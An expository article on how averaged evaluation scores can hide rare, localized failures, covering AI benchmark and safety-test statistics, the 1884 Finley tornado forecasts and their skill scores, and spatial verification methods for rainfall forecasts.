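# Evaluation metrics that hide localized catastrophic failures in AI systems

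## How an average can hide a region of failure

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by scoring it on many test cases and combining the results into one aggregate score, most often a mean, such as the percentage of right answers. A system can have a good aggregate score and still fail badly in a small part of the situations it meets, such as with one type of patient, in one kind of weather, or on one sort of question. These localized failures matter most where a single error can do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, driving, storm warnings, and chatbots' handling of dangerous requests. Weather forecasters have argued about how to score rare, local events since the nineteenth century. Machine learning researchers took up the question much later, partly through work on fairness.

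*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023) describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown of the results showed that it misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. The 90% figure was correct for the whole test set but of little use to anyone planning to run the program on darker-skinned women.

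### The mean as a sum over regions

The *input distribution* is the set of cases a system may meet, together with how often each comes up. The *loss* is a number for how badly the system did on one case. In the simplest scheme, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A *region* is a set of inputs that are alike in some stated way, and sometimes it is a literal place. *SAFE* (2025), a software package for checking AI weather models, breaks down their accuracy by country, subregion, income level, and land or water. Every model tested had uneven skill on all four attributes.

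Now divide all inputs into regions that do not overlap. If region *k* holds a share $w_k$ of the inputs and the system's mean loss there is $e_k$, then

$$\text{mean error} = w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_K e_K.$$

Suppose a system fails on every input in a region that holds 0.1% of all inputs. Those failures contribute 0.1 percentage points to its mean error. If the system errs on 2% of everything else, its mean error is 2.098%, compared with 2% for a system that errs equally often everywhere. A test of 1,000 random cases cannot reliably detect this 0.098-point gap. Sampling noise alone typically shifts the score by about 0.44 points, and there is a 37% chance that the test contains no case from the region. A third system that always fails in the region but errs on only 1.8% of other inputs has a mean error of 1.898%, so a leaderboard would rank it above the system that errs on 2% of inputs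 everywhere.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes large networks that were highly accurate on average and consistently wrong on atypical groups, because they had learned correlations that held for most of the data but not for those groups. Training the networks to minimize their loss on the worst group, with stronger regularization (limits on how closely a network fits its training data), raised accuracy on that group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

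### Four ways a failure stays out of the score

An average can hide a region of failure because the region has low weight, as in the example above, or because it is missing or nearly missing from the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a short proof that, in the second case, a clean result puts no limit on failures in real use. If every failure lies in a region that makes up almost none of the test prompts but almost all of real use, the system can pass the test perfectly and fail nearly every user. Adding more test prompts from the same source hardly helps. To rule this out, a tester needs some assumption linking the test to real use.

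Kaur compared the widely cited adversarial prompt sets AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attackers, so the gap doesn't show how well the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Tests of knowledge have a similar problem. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that test makers often take their questions from standardized exams and Wikipedia trivia, which leaves out local histories, indigenous plant knowledge and niche technical specifications.

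The scoring rule itself may be at fault. Suppose storms occur on ten of 1,000 days. A forecaster who predicts eight of them (hits), fails to predict two (misses) and predicts storms on 15 days without one (false alarms) makes 17 errors and is right 98.3% of the time. A forecaster who never predicts a storm makes ten errors and scores 99%. Tornado forecasting ran into this problem in 1884. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so when the base rate (how often the event occurs among all cases) is low, a forecaster who tries to predict the event can score lower than one who never does.

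Randomness within the system can also hide failures. A language model draws its words at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Testers who ask only once will usually see the common answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one small model produced harmful output on 1.6% of harmful requests when it answered each once, and on 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

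These faults need different fixes. Reweighting helps when the test covers a region thinly, but not when it omits the region entirely. Asking each question many times helps only with failures that occur on some attempts at a question and not others.

### What a clean test can rule out

If a test covers the right cases and the system passes all of them, the number of trials determines how high a failure rate the result can exclude. If the system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and because $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when *p* is small, $p \approx 3/n$. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended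 this result, known as the rule of three, to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death or complication.

By this rule, 3,000 clean trials leave a failure rate of up to 0.1% possible at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about a million failures, and Angell and colleagues note that people already query language models billions of times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 clean trials aren't enough to show that. Most published safety tests are much smaller. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts leaves a failure rate of up to 0.57% possible, and a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 items, so a clean run on it would leave a rate of up to 0.14% possible.

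The calculation assumes independent trials, so it overstates how much the test shows. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. Reports rarely include the information needed to make this correction. Across nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found one measurement reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials, and none that stated how strongly the trials depended on each other.

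Random testing gives much weaker bounds on the failure rate within a small region than on the overall rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients by age or gender as well as to whole trials, and the same can be done with regions of AI inputs. A random test of 3,000 cases will contain about three from the region with 0.1% of inputs. If all three succeed, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate inside the region. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 failure-free cases from the region, which requires about 300,000 random cases or a tester who already suspects the region and samples it on purpose.

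Small tests are still useful, as Kaur explicitly argues. For a failure that occurs in 1% of trials, requiring 299 clean prompts, meaning prompts that produce no failure, keeps the risk of wrongly passing the system below 5%. Seven of the eight suites are that large. A skilled search can also provide more evidence than a large number of prompts. For illustration, suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign by that team would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts against a failure rate of one in 1,000. Laboratories routinely build reference models on which they could measure how often their attackers break an unsafe model, but almost none report the result.

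### Scores that look at the bad cases

The most direct alternative to the mean is the *worst-group score*, which is the lowest score among groups that are each scored separately. It exposes the failing 0.1% region if someone has defined that region, labelled its cases and collected enough of them. But each group's score is also an average, so it can hide a smaller region of failure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a test of this on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures. One training method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than its rivals on the original data, but its performance fell by about 34.7% when the researchers changed the mix of species within the minority group.

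Other measures don't require dividing cases into groups. The 95% *quantile*, called value at risk in finance, is the loss that 95% of cases do not exceed. *Conditional value at risk* at the same level is the mean loss of the worst 5% of cases. It equals $\mathbb{E}[L \mid L \ge q_{95}]$, where *L* is the loss and $q_{95}$ is the quantile, unless many cases tie at the quantile.

If 960 of 1,000 cases have a loss of 0.01 and the other 40 have a loss of 1, the mean loss is about 0.05. The 95% quantile is only 0.01, because all 40 disasters lie beyond it. Conditional value at risk, here the mean of the worst 5% of cases, is 0.80, which is high enough to reveal the failures. But with only one disaster in the 1,000 cases, it falls to 0.03, because it also dilutes a tiny region of failure, though twenty times less than the mean does. It also needs graded losses. Under pass-or-fail scoring with a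 2% error rate, the worst 5% of cases contain all the failures, so the result is 40% wherever those failures lie and adds nothing to the mean.

At least on the 901 socially sensitive prompts in *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), a model's mean harm was a decent guide to its tail, the rare and severe end of its outcomes. Three language models, two of them among the eleven being tested, graded the answers, and *SHARP* compared each model's mean harm with the mean of its worst 5%. It concludes that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its table of overall harm scores gives this thin support. Ranking the eleven models by mean and by tail produces the same order except for one swap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly better mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) and a slightly worse tail (3.78 against 3.50). The differences between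 some neighbouring models were also not statistically significant.

Scores that give heavy weight to the worst cases can depend on very few tasks. The benchmark SWE-fficiency rates coding agents by how much they speed up software. It combines results from 498 tasks using a harmonic mean, in which a result near zero has a very large influence. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) calculates that the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the score's weight, depending on the agent. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for a third. Penalizing such failures heavily may well be right, but a gap between two agents on this benchmark could be due to a handful of tasks.

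### Why people average, and who picks the weights

A mean uses every case in a test, so it becomes less noisy as the test grows, whereas the score for a region depends on the few cases inside it. Averages also make models easy to compare, and the resulting rankings can be stable. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of 13 models on financial tasks, found the same top three whichever of its nine metrics the researchers dropped, though all three models could still fail in the same region. Testing also costs money, which favours a measure that needs fewer cases. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run of HELM, a broad language-model benchmark, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours on specialized chips.

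The average is less stable when developers have a reason to raise their scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) ranks the arithmetic mean among the easiest scoring rules to manipulate, because large gains on a few tasks can change the leaderboard.

Burnell and colleagues accepted in 2023 that averages are useful, but they also wanted researchers to break results down by features likely to matter, build benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and publish the result for every test case with its labels. They cite an earlier count in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. One of their examples is a breast-cancer system that beat six radiologists overall but missed cancers that all six had found. They acknowledged that labelling takes labour and that anyone who divides the data finely enough will find a group with poor results by chance.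 Badhe and colleagues wrote in 2026 that industry leaderboards still rarely publish such breakdowns.

Several writers raised a more basic objection in 2026, that no average is neutral. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) formalizes this by giving each model a list of error rates, one per criterion. A set of weights turns the list into a single number, and each set of weights produces its own ordering of the models. In the earlier example, the system with the hole wins when the region has a weight of 0.1% and loses once the weight passes about 0.2%. Counting every case equally is also a choice of weights. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, that choice makes sports understanding count as much as causal reasoning.

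*ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the point to charts of AI progress, where the slopes and sudden bends also depend on how much weight each task gets. Its author claims no real background in statistics, but the conclusion follows from the formula. One practical response is to publish the results for each group of tasks and let readers choose the weights. A recent prototype leaderboard lets users reweight groups of prompts and recompute the ranking. This works only for groups the benchmark includes, because a region without test cases has no error rate to weight.

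## The tornado forecasts of 1884 and the score for never warning

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day he studied the latest weather maps and declared each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over an eight-hour period. In July he reported that more than 95% of his forecasts had proved correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results for March, April and May into one table:

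| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Critics noticed this within weeks. In a letter to *Science* that August, a writer who signed as "G." pointed out that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. The 51 tornado cases make up 1.8% of the total, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado misses all of them.

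Finley's score differs from the score for never warning only because of the top row of the table, where each hit adds one correct forecast and each false alarm removes one. He had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so he made 44 fewer correct forecasts than he would have by never warning. A warning therefore raises the percentage correct only if a tornado is more likely than not, and a forecaster who cared only about this score would not warn when the chance was 40%. Finley's eight-hour forecasts in May did beat never warning, because they had eight hits and only two false alarms. They were 98.6% correct, against 97.5% for never warning.

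His forecasts did contain information. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. If he had issued 100 warnings at random, he could have expected about two hits. Some of the warnings scored as false alarms may also have been correct, because he counted only reported funnel clouds and admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts.

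### Five scores from the same table

The *hit rate* is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28/51 or 0.55. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of his warnings that no tornado followed, 72/100 or 0.72. A forecaster can easily improve either one at the expense of the other. Warning everywhere every day gives a perfect hit rate, and warning only when a tornado is almost certain gives a very low false alarm ratio.

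The geologist G. K. Gilbert published a reply to Finley in September 1884 with two scores that combine both kinds of error. Write *a* for hits, *b* for false alarms, *c* for misses and *n* for all forecasts. The first score, now called the *critical success index* (CSI), is

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{a}{a+b+c} = \frac{28}{123} = 0.23.$$

It leaves out the 2,680 quiet cases, so nobody can raise it by correctly forecasting nothing. Gilbert was dissatisfied with it all the same, because its value depends on how common the event is. Treating "no tornado" as the event and scoring the same forecasts gives 0.97. His second score subtracts the hits that a random forecaster would expect with the same number of warnings, $a_r = (a+b)(a+c)/n = 1.8$:

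$$\frac{a-a_r}{a+b+c-a_r} = \frac{28-1.8}{123-1.8} = 0.22.$$

This score is the same whether he defined the event as a tornado or as no tornado. It counts only hits beyond those expected by chance, but chance hits are so scarce with rare events that the correction hardly changes the CSI here.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score that November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random one the rest, and he used the infallible forecaster's share as the measure of success. This share equals the hit rate minus the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of tornado-free cases with a warning. (The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed.) For Finley, the score is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52.

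Later researchers kept reinventing these scores. According to Murphy, Gilbert's first score was renamed the threat score in 1949 and the critical success index (CSI) in 1975. The CSI is also known as the Jaccard coefficient, and Peirce's score is called Youden's *J* in medical testing. The F1 score, very common in machine learning, equals 2*a*/(2*a*+*b*+*c*), or 0.37 for Finley's forecasts. It always ranks two systems in the same order as the CSI.

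### The price of a missed tornado

Gilbert's two scores and Peirce's all give zero to the forecaster who never warns, which solves the original problem. They disagree about how freely a forecaster should warn. Suppose a third forecaster catches 46 of the 51 tornadoes but raises 500 false alarms:

| | Finley | Never warns | Warns freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 0 | 46 |
| False alarms | 72 | 0 | 500 |
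| Percent correct | 96.6 | 98.2 | 82.0 |
| CSI | 0.23 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Gilbert's second score | 0.22 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Peirce's score | 0.52 | 0 | 0.72 |

Peirce's score rates the forecaster who warns freely well above Finley, while the other scores rate that forecaster well below him. Turning a miss into a hit adds 1/51 to Peirce's score and an extra false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so one more hit offsets 54 false alarms. Adding one warning to Finley's table improves the percentage correct if the chance of a tornado is above 50%, the CSI if it is above about 19%, and Peirce's score if it is above the base rate of 1.8%.

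Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that Peirce's score is the only adequate one in the forecasting literature for rare and severe events. It corrects for chance and, when the event is rare, penalizes a miss more than a false alarm. It also measures how often forecasters gave the right forecast given what happened, whereas the false alarm ratio measures how often no event followed a warning. They compare two forecasters who each have five hits and 500 correct "no" forecasts. One has five false alarms and one miss, and the other has one false alarm and five misses. Both are 98.8% correct, but Peirce's score is 0.82 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

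The choice of score can change when a forecaster should warn. Some avalanche forecasters look up the past days most similar to today and forecast an avalanche if enough of those days had one. Ebert and Milne reanalysed a study of this method to see how many avalanche days should trigger a forecast. In the Swiss data, Peirce's score was highest with a threshold of two days, and the Heidke score, a chance-corrected version of percent correct, was highest with three. In the Scottish data, the best threshold was three days for Peirce's score and five for the Heidke score.

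Ebert and Milne accept that Peirce's score encourages more warnings and consider this a virtue. The weak point in their case is how the score weighs false alarms against caught tornadoes. One caught tornado offsets 54 false alarms, a figure that depends only on how often tornadoes occurred in Finley's districts and not on the harm done by a tornado or a false alarm. If tornadoes were half as common and just as deadly, each one caught would offset about twice as many false alarms. Nichols gave a better answer in 1890, arguing that the probability needed to justify a warning should depend on what people gain when it comes true and lose when it doesn't. False alarms certainly worried the Signal Corps. Its chief wrote in 1887 that tornado predictions would probably do more harm than the tornadoes, and for many years American forecasters avoided the word "tornado" altogether.

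A hit rate may therefore rise only because forecasters have become more willing to warn. Glahn (2005) discusses an analysis of modern US tornado warnings, which meteorologists still judge with the same kind of table. The analysis found that in the late 1990s the hit rate rose and the false alarm ratio rose slightly, which is consistent with forecasters lowering their threshold for warning while the quality of their forecasts did not change much.

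### Why good forecasts of very rare events score near zero

Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of Finley's cases. Most of these scores stop being informative when events are much rarer. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, worked out how the scores behave as the base rate *p* approaches zero. They assumed that the ratio of warnings to events approaches a constant and that the hit rate shrinks as a power of the base rate, $H \approx \kappa p^{\delta}$. A random forecaster has $\delta = 1$, and a skilful one has a smaller $\delta$, so its hit rate falls more slowly. The percentage correct then tends to 100 for every forecaster, including the random one. The CSI, Gilbert's second score and Peirce's score all tend to zero, even for a skilful forecaster, unless the hit rate levels off above zero. Stephenson and colleagues knew of no documented case of that in weather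 forecasting.

They tested this on 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, raising the amount of rain that counted as an event. They compared the Met Office's model with random forecasts and with a crude rule that the next six hours would be like the last six. Above 10 mm, the percentage correct was close to 100 for all three, so it barely separated them. The hit rate fell with an exponent of about 0.21 for the Met Office's model and about 0.48 for the crude rule.

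The following table shows the effect for an idealized forecaster with $\delta = 0.21$ and $\kappa = 1$ who issues as many warnings as there are events. The last column is a newer score, explained below.

| Base rate | Percent correct | Hit rate | CSI | Peirce's score | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.3 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 98.8 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 99.85 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
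| 0.01% | 99.98 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.66 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, this forecaster catches 23% of events, while the same number of warnings issued at random would catch 0.1%. A reader could easily miss that difference in a CSI of 0.13 and conclude that nobody can forecast such events.

The low scores are still accurate. At a base rate of 0.01%, the forecaster misses 86% of events, and anyone relying on the warnings needs to know that. The problem is using the same score to judge whether a forecaster has skill, or to compare skill at forecasting ordinary rain with skill at forecasting extreme rain.

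### The symmetric extremal dependence index

Stephenson and colleagues' own remedy was a score that measures how slowly the hit rate falls as events become rarer. It used only the hits and misses, so a forecaster who always warned got a perfect 1. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, fixed this by bringing in the false alarm rate. Their *symmetric extremal dependence index* (SEDI) uses the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*:

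$$\text{SEDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H - \ln(1-F) + \ln(1-H)}{\ln F + \ln H + \ln(1-F) + \ln(1-H)}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and random forecasts score about 0. Finley's *H* of 0.549 and *F* of 0.026 give −3.81/−5.07, or 0.75.

Apart from its sign, the numerator is the logarithm of the *odds ratio*, which is the odds of a tornado after a warning (28 to 72) divided by the odds after no warning (23 to 2,680). For Finley the odds ratio is 45. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, wrongly describes this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, when only 28 of the 100 forecasts were hits. If the forecaster is better than chance, the odds ratio grows without limit as events become rarer, and the denominator of SEDI offsets this growth.

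SEDI depends only on *H* and *F*, so it doesn't change just because a season has more tornadoes. If tornadoes had occurred in 10% of cases and Finley had kept the same hit rate and false alarm rate, his CSI would have risen from 0.23 to 0.44, while his SEDI would have stayed at 0.75. Peirce's score has this property too, but it shrinks towards zero when forecasters turn to more extreme events and their hit rate drops.

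SEDI is a poor guide to whether a forecaster warns too often. The forecaster in the earlier example who warns freely issues almost 11 warnings per tornado and scores 0.86, well above Finley's 0.75. Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating the index only after adjusting the warning threshold so that there are as many warnings as events, and suggest reporting the original bias separately. The adjustment is easy for a forecast of rainfall in millimetres, but Finley left only yes-or-no forecasts, which have no threshold to adjust. He issued about twice as many warnings as there were tornadoes, so his score is a rough description of the table and a poor basis for comparing him with anyone else.

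The small number of tornadoes adds more uncertainty. Ferro and Stephenson's formula gives a standard error of about 0.06, or a 95% range of roughly 0.63 to 0.87. That range is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes adjusted forecasts and independent cases, and one storm system can produce tornadoes in several districts. If five of Finley's 28 hits had been misses, his SEDI would have been 0.68. The index is also undefined when any cell of the table is zero, so it can't score a forecaster who never warns or one who never misses.

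Wladimir Köppen, a German meteorologist, concluded in 1893 that no single number could express the worth of a set of forecasts, and he recommended publishing tables of what happened after each kind of forecast. Murphy largely agreed a century later. For yes-or-no forecasts, the table has only four counts, so there is little reason to omit it.

Even the full table counts every forecast as right or wrong, with no credit for being close. If a tornado touched down a mile outside a district where Finley had warned, he could get a false alarm there and a miss in the neighboring district, the same result as if he had warned a district across the country. By 1887 one critic, Henry Hazen, wanted to give partial credit according to distance, but the standard scores still give none. In *The Spatial Verification Method Intercomparison Project*, Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues compared two forecasts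 of the same patch of rain, one right beside the real patch and one much farther away, and the traditional scores were identical.

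## Rain forecast in slightly the wrong place

Around 2000, scores that gave no credit for close forecasts became a practical problem for people who build weather models. A model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the weather in each one, so smaller boxes allow narrower bands of rain and sharper effects of mountains. *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?* (Mass, Ovens and colleagues, 2001) checked two years of forecasts for western Washington State, made with boxes 36, 12 and 4 km wide. Rainfall scores improved between 36 and 12 km but generally got worse between 12 and 4 km. Earlier studies based on people's judgement had found that boxes of 10 km or less usually gave more realistic weather. The full paper, *Does increasing horizontal resolution produce more skillful forecasts?* (2002), includes a case in which the 4 km model produced more realistic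 weather patterns, but its scores did not improve because of a small timing error.

The 4 km model deserved some of its worse scores because it predicted too much rain on windward slopes and mountain crests, although it did better than the 12 km model when the rain on those slopes was heavy. But scores also got worse elsewhere as grids became finer, and *Beyond Correlation and RMSE* (Gilleland, 2024) attributes this more to the scores than to the models. A finer grid has more points at which a forecast can be wrong, and the standard scores count one misplaced storm as two errors.

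### Two errors for one mistake

Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in cell 4 of a row of ten cells and none falls elsewhere. Forecast A puts 10 mm in cell 5, and forecast B has no rain at all. A is wrong by 10 mm in two cells, with a miss in cell 4 and a false alarm in cell 5, so its mean absolute error is 2 mm. B has only the miss, so its mean absolute error is 1 mm. Counting A's misplaced rain as two errors is called the *double penalty*. Because of it, a forecaster could get a lower error by predicting no rain than by predicting the right amount one cell away.

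Squared error also makes blurred forecasts look good. A forecast of 1 mm in every cell has a mean squared error of 9, against 10 for B and 20 for A. It has the right total but gives no hint of heavy rain anywhere. Goeber and Wilson show in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* that if a forecast has a correlation of *R* with what happened, its squared error is lowest when its variability is *R* times the real variability. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecaster gets the lowest squared error by smoothing away 40% of the variation. The same effect is why AI weather models trained on squared error tend to blur their forecasts.

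Whether A is the better forecast depends on who uses it. Haiden and Lledó argue in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* (2023) that A is better, because anyone issuing warnings would look at the neighbouring points too. Gilleland gives the example of a storm predicted beside a river's catchment instead of over it. That forecast is very bad for whoever manages the river but very good for an airline that has to route a plane around the storm.

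### The Fractions Skill Score

*Spatial verification* methods score a forecast map by comparing areas or features instead of single points. The best known is the *Fractions Skill Score* (FSS), which Roberts and Lean developed at the UK Met Office and described in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events* (2008). Researchers still use it to evaluate AI models, for example in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026).

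The calculation starts with a threshold, say 1 mm. In both the forecast and the observations, every cell with more rain than that becomes a 1 and every other cell becomes a 0. This discards the amounts, so 2 mm and 200 mm both become 1.

The next step is to choose a neighbourhood width and find the share of ones in each cell's neighbourhood. With a width of 3, the neighbourhood of cell 3 is cells 2, 3 and 4. The observed fractions are 1/3 in cells 3, 4 and 5, and zero elsewhere. A's fractions are 1/3 in cells 4, 5 and 6, and zero elsewhere. On a map, the neighbourhoods are squares.

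The next step is to square the difference between the forecast fraction $f_i$ and the observed fraction $o_i$ in each cell and add up the results. For A, the fractions are equal in cells 4 and 5 and differ by 1/3 in cells 3 and 6, so the sum is 2/9.

That sum depends heavily on how much rain there was, so the last step divides it by the largest value it could have taken. This is the sum of all the squared fractions in both fields, which occurs when the forecast and observed fractions do not overlap anywhere. For A it is 3/9 + 3/9 = 6/9. The score is

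$$\text{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_i o_i^2} = 1 - \frac{2/9}{6/9} = 0.67.$$

The table adds a forecast C, which puts the rain in cell 8.

| Forecast | Width 1 | Width 3 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one cell off) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| C (four cells off) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B (no rain) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B scores zero at any width because all its fractions are zero, which makes the two sums in the formula equal. A and C have the same mean absolute error, but their FSS differs once the neighbourhood is wider than a single cell. For a narrow band of rain displaced by *d* cells, *How to Derive Skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2025) gives the formula FSS = 1 − *d*/*w*, where *w* is the width of the neighbourhood. The formula holds when *w* is at least *d*, and it reproduces the values for A and C.

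### Reading the score across scales

Forecasters usually calculate the FSS for many neighbourhood widths and find the smallest at which the score is high enough. Roberts and Lean proposed a target of 0.5 plus half the base rate. Heavy rain covers little of a map, so the target is close to 0.5 in practice, and that became the usual guide. By the formula above, a displaced band of rain reaches 0.5 when the neighbourhood is twice as wide as the displacement. A forecast that first reaches 0.5 at a width of 100 km may therefore have its rain about 50 km out of place.

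Haiden and Lledó applied the score to daily rainfall over Europe from the main high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For a threshold of 1 mm in December 2019, the forecasts scored above 0.5 at nearly all scales tested, up to about 200 km, and nearly all lead times up to ten days. In June 2019, when more of the rain falls in showers, they dropped below 0.5 after eight or nine days even at 100 to 200 km. At 20 mm, winter forecasts had some skill only at short range and large scales, and summer forecasts had little. Much of the improvement at larger scales came from the first step, from single grid points to three-by-three blocks.

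The FSS also largely resolved the puzzle of the finer models, at least for British summer storms. Roberts and Lean ran a weather model with grid boxes 12, 4 and 1 km wide on ten days of showers and thunderstorms, with four forecasts a day. When they scored the location of the wettest 5% of each map, the 1 km model reached the target score at a scale of 65 km, compared with 84 km for the 12 km model. The 4 km model was hardly better than the 12 km one. Near the scale of single grid points, all three models scored much lower and differed little.

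These are averages over 40 forecasts, and Roberts and Lean warn that people often overlook how much individual forecasts vary. On 3 August 2004 the 1 km model reached the target at about 15 km. On 27 April 2004 it put an area of thunderstorms in the wrong place, did worse than a random forecast at scales up to about 85 km, and reached the target only at 180 km. The 12 km model did slightly better that day.

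### Objects and distances

Skok and Lledó (2024), in *Spatial Verification of Global Precipitation Forecasts*, sort spatial methods into five overlapping families: neighbourhood methods (which include the FSS), feature-based methods, distance measures, scale separation and field deformation.

Feature-based methods treat each area of rain as an object. The Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation (MODE) smooths the forecast and observed rain maps, applies a threshold, and labels each connected patch that remains as an object. It then compares every forecast object with every observed one on properties such as position, area and orientation, combines the comparisons for each pair into a single "interest" value, and matches the objects that are similar enough. For A, ignoring the smoothing, the result would be one pair of objects of equal size, with the forecast object one cell too far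 to the right. This result is more useful to a model developer than an FSS of 0.67 because it shows what to fix.

Pairing forecast storms with observed ones can be difficult. For C, the user has to decide whether rain four cells away is the same storm. If it is, C has one displaced storm, but otherwise C has a miss and a false alarm, so the double penalty applies again. Gilleland warns that results can be highly sensitive to such settings, and that automatic labelling can produce objects with no meteorological meaning.

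Distance measures give the error in cells or kilometres. The *Hausdorff distance* is the largest distance from any rainy cell in either map to the nearest rainy cell in the other. Suppose a forecast has rain in cells 5 and 10, but rain fell only in cell 4. The Hausdorff distance is 6, entirely because of cell 10. The *mean error distance* is an average instead of a maximum, and is calculated separately from each map. It is 1 from the observed rain to the nearest forecast rain, and (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 from the forecast rain to the nearest observed rain. The gap between the two values suggests a false alarm far from any real rain.

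A single cell can greatly change the Hausdorff distance. Statisticians usually criticize this sensitivity, but Gilleland (2021) points out in *Novel measures for summarizing high-resolution forecast performance* that it can be an advantage for small, intense storms. The sensitivity makes the Hausdorff distance a worst-case score for maps, with the usual weakness that one bad radar reading can determine the result.

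*Optimal transport* also uses the amounts of rain. It finds the way to move all the forecast water to where the rain really fell that keeps the total distance travelled as small as possible. The average distance each millimetre travels is the *Wasserstein distance*. The time needed to calculate it exactly grows with the cube of the number of points, which is far too slow for ECMWF's grid of about 6.5 million. Skok and Lledó use a shortcut called the Precipitation Attribution Distance. It first scales the two maps to the same total. Then it picks a random rainy point in one map, finds the nearest rain in the other, matches the smaller of the two amounts, and subtracts it from both. It repeats this, alternating between the maps, until no water is left.

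Suppose a forecast puts 6 mm of rain in cell 5 and 4 mm in cell 8, but all 10 mm fell in cell 4. The method starts at cell 4 and uses the nearest forecast rain first, so it moves 6 mm one cell from cell 5. It then moves the remaining 4 mm four cells from cell 8. The average distance is (6 × 1 + 4 × 4)/10 = 2.2 cells. In seven years of ECMWF forecasts, the location errors measured this way grew steadily with lead time in every region. This was more a demonstration than a test of the model, since the "observations" were short-range forecasts from the same model.

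Scaling the totals removes any error in the overall amount, so a forecast of 20 mm in cell 5 gets the same distance as A. Other errors can be counted as displacement. If a model always forecasts too much rain over one region, the method has to move the surplus elsewhere, possibly a long way. Skok and Lledó therefore suggest a maximum distance for matching, and strongly recommend reporting the unmatched rain with the score.

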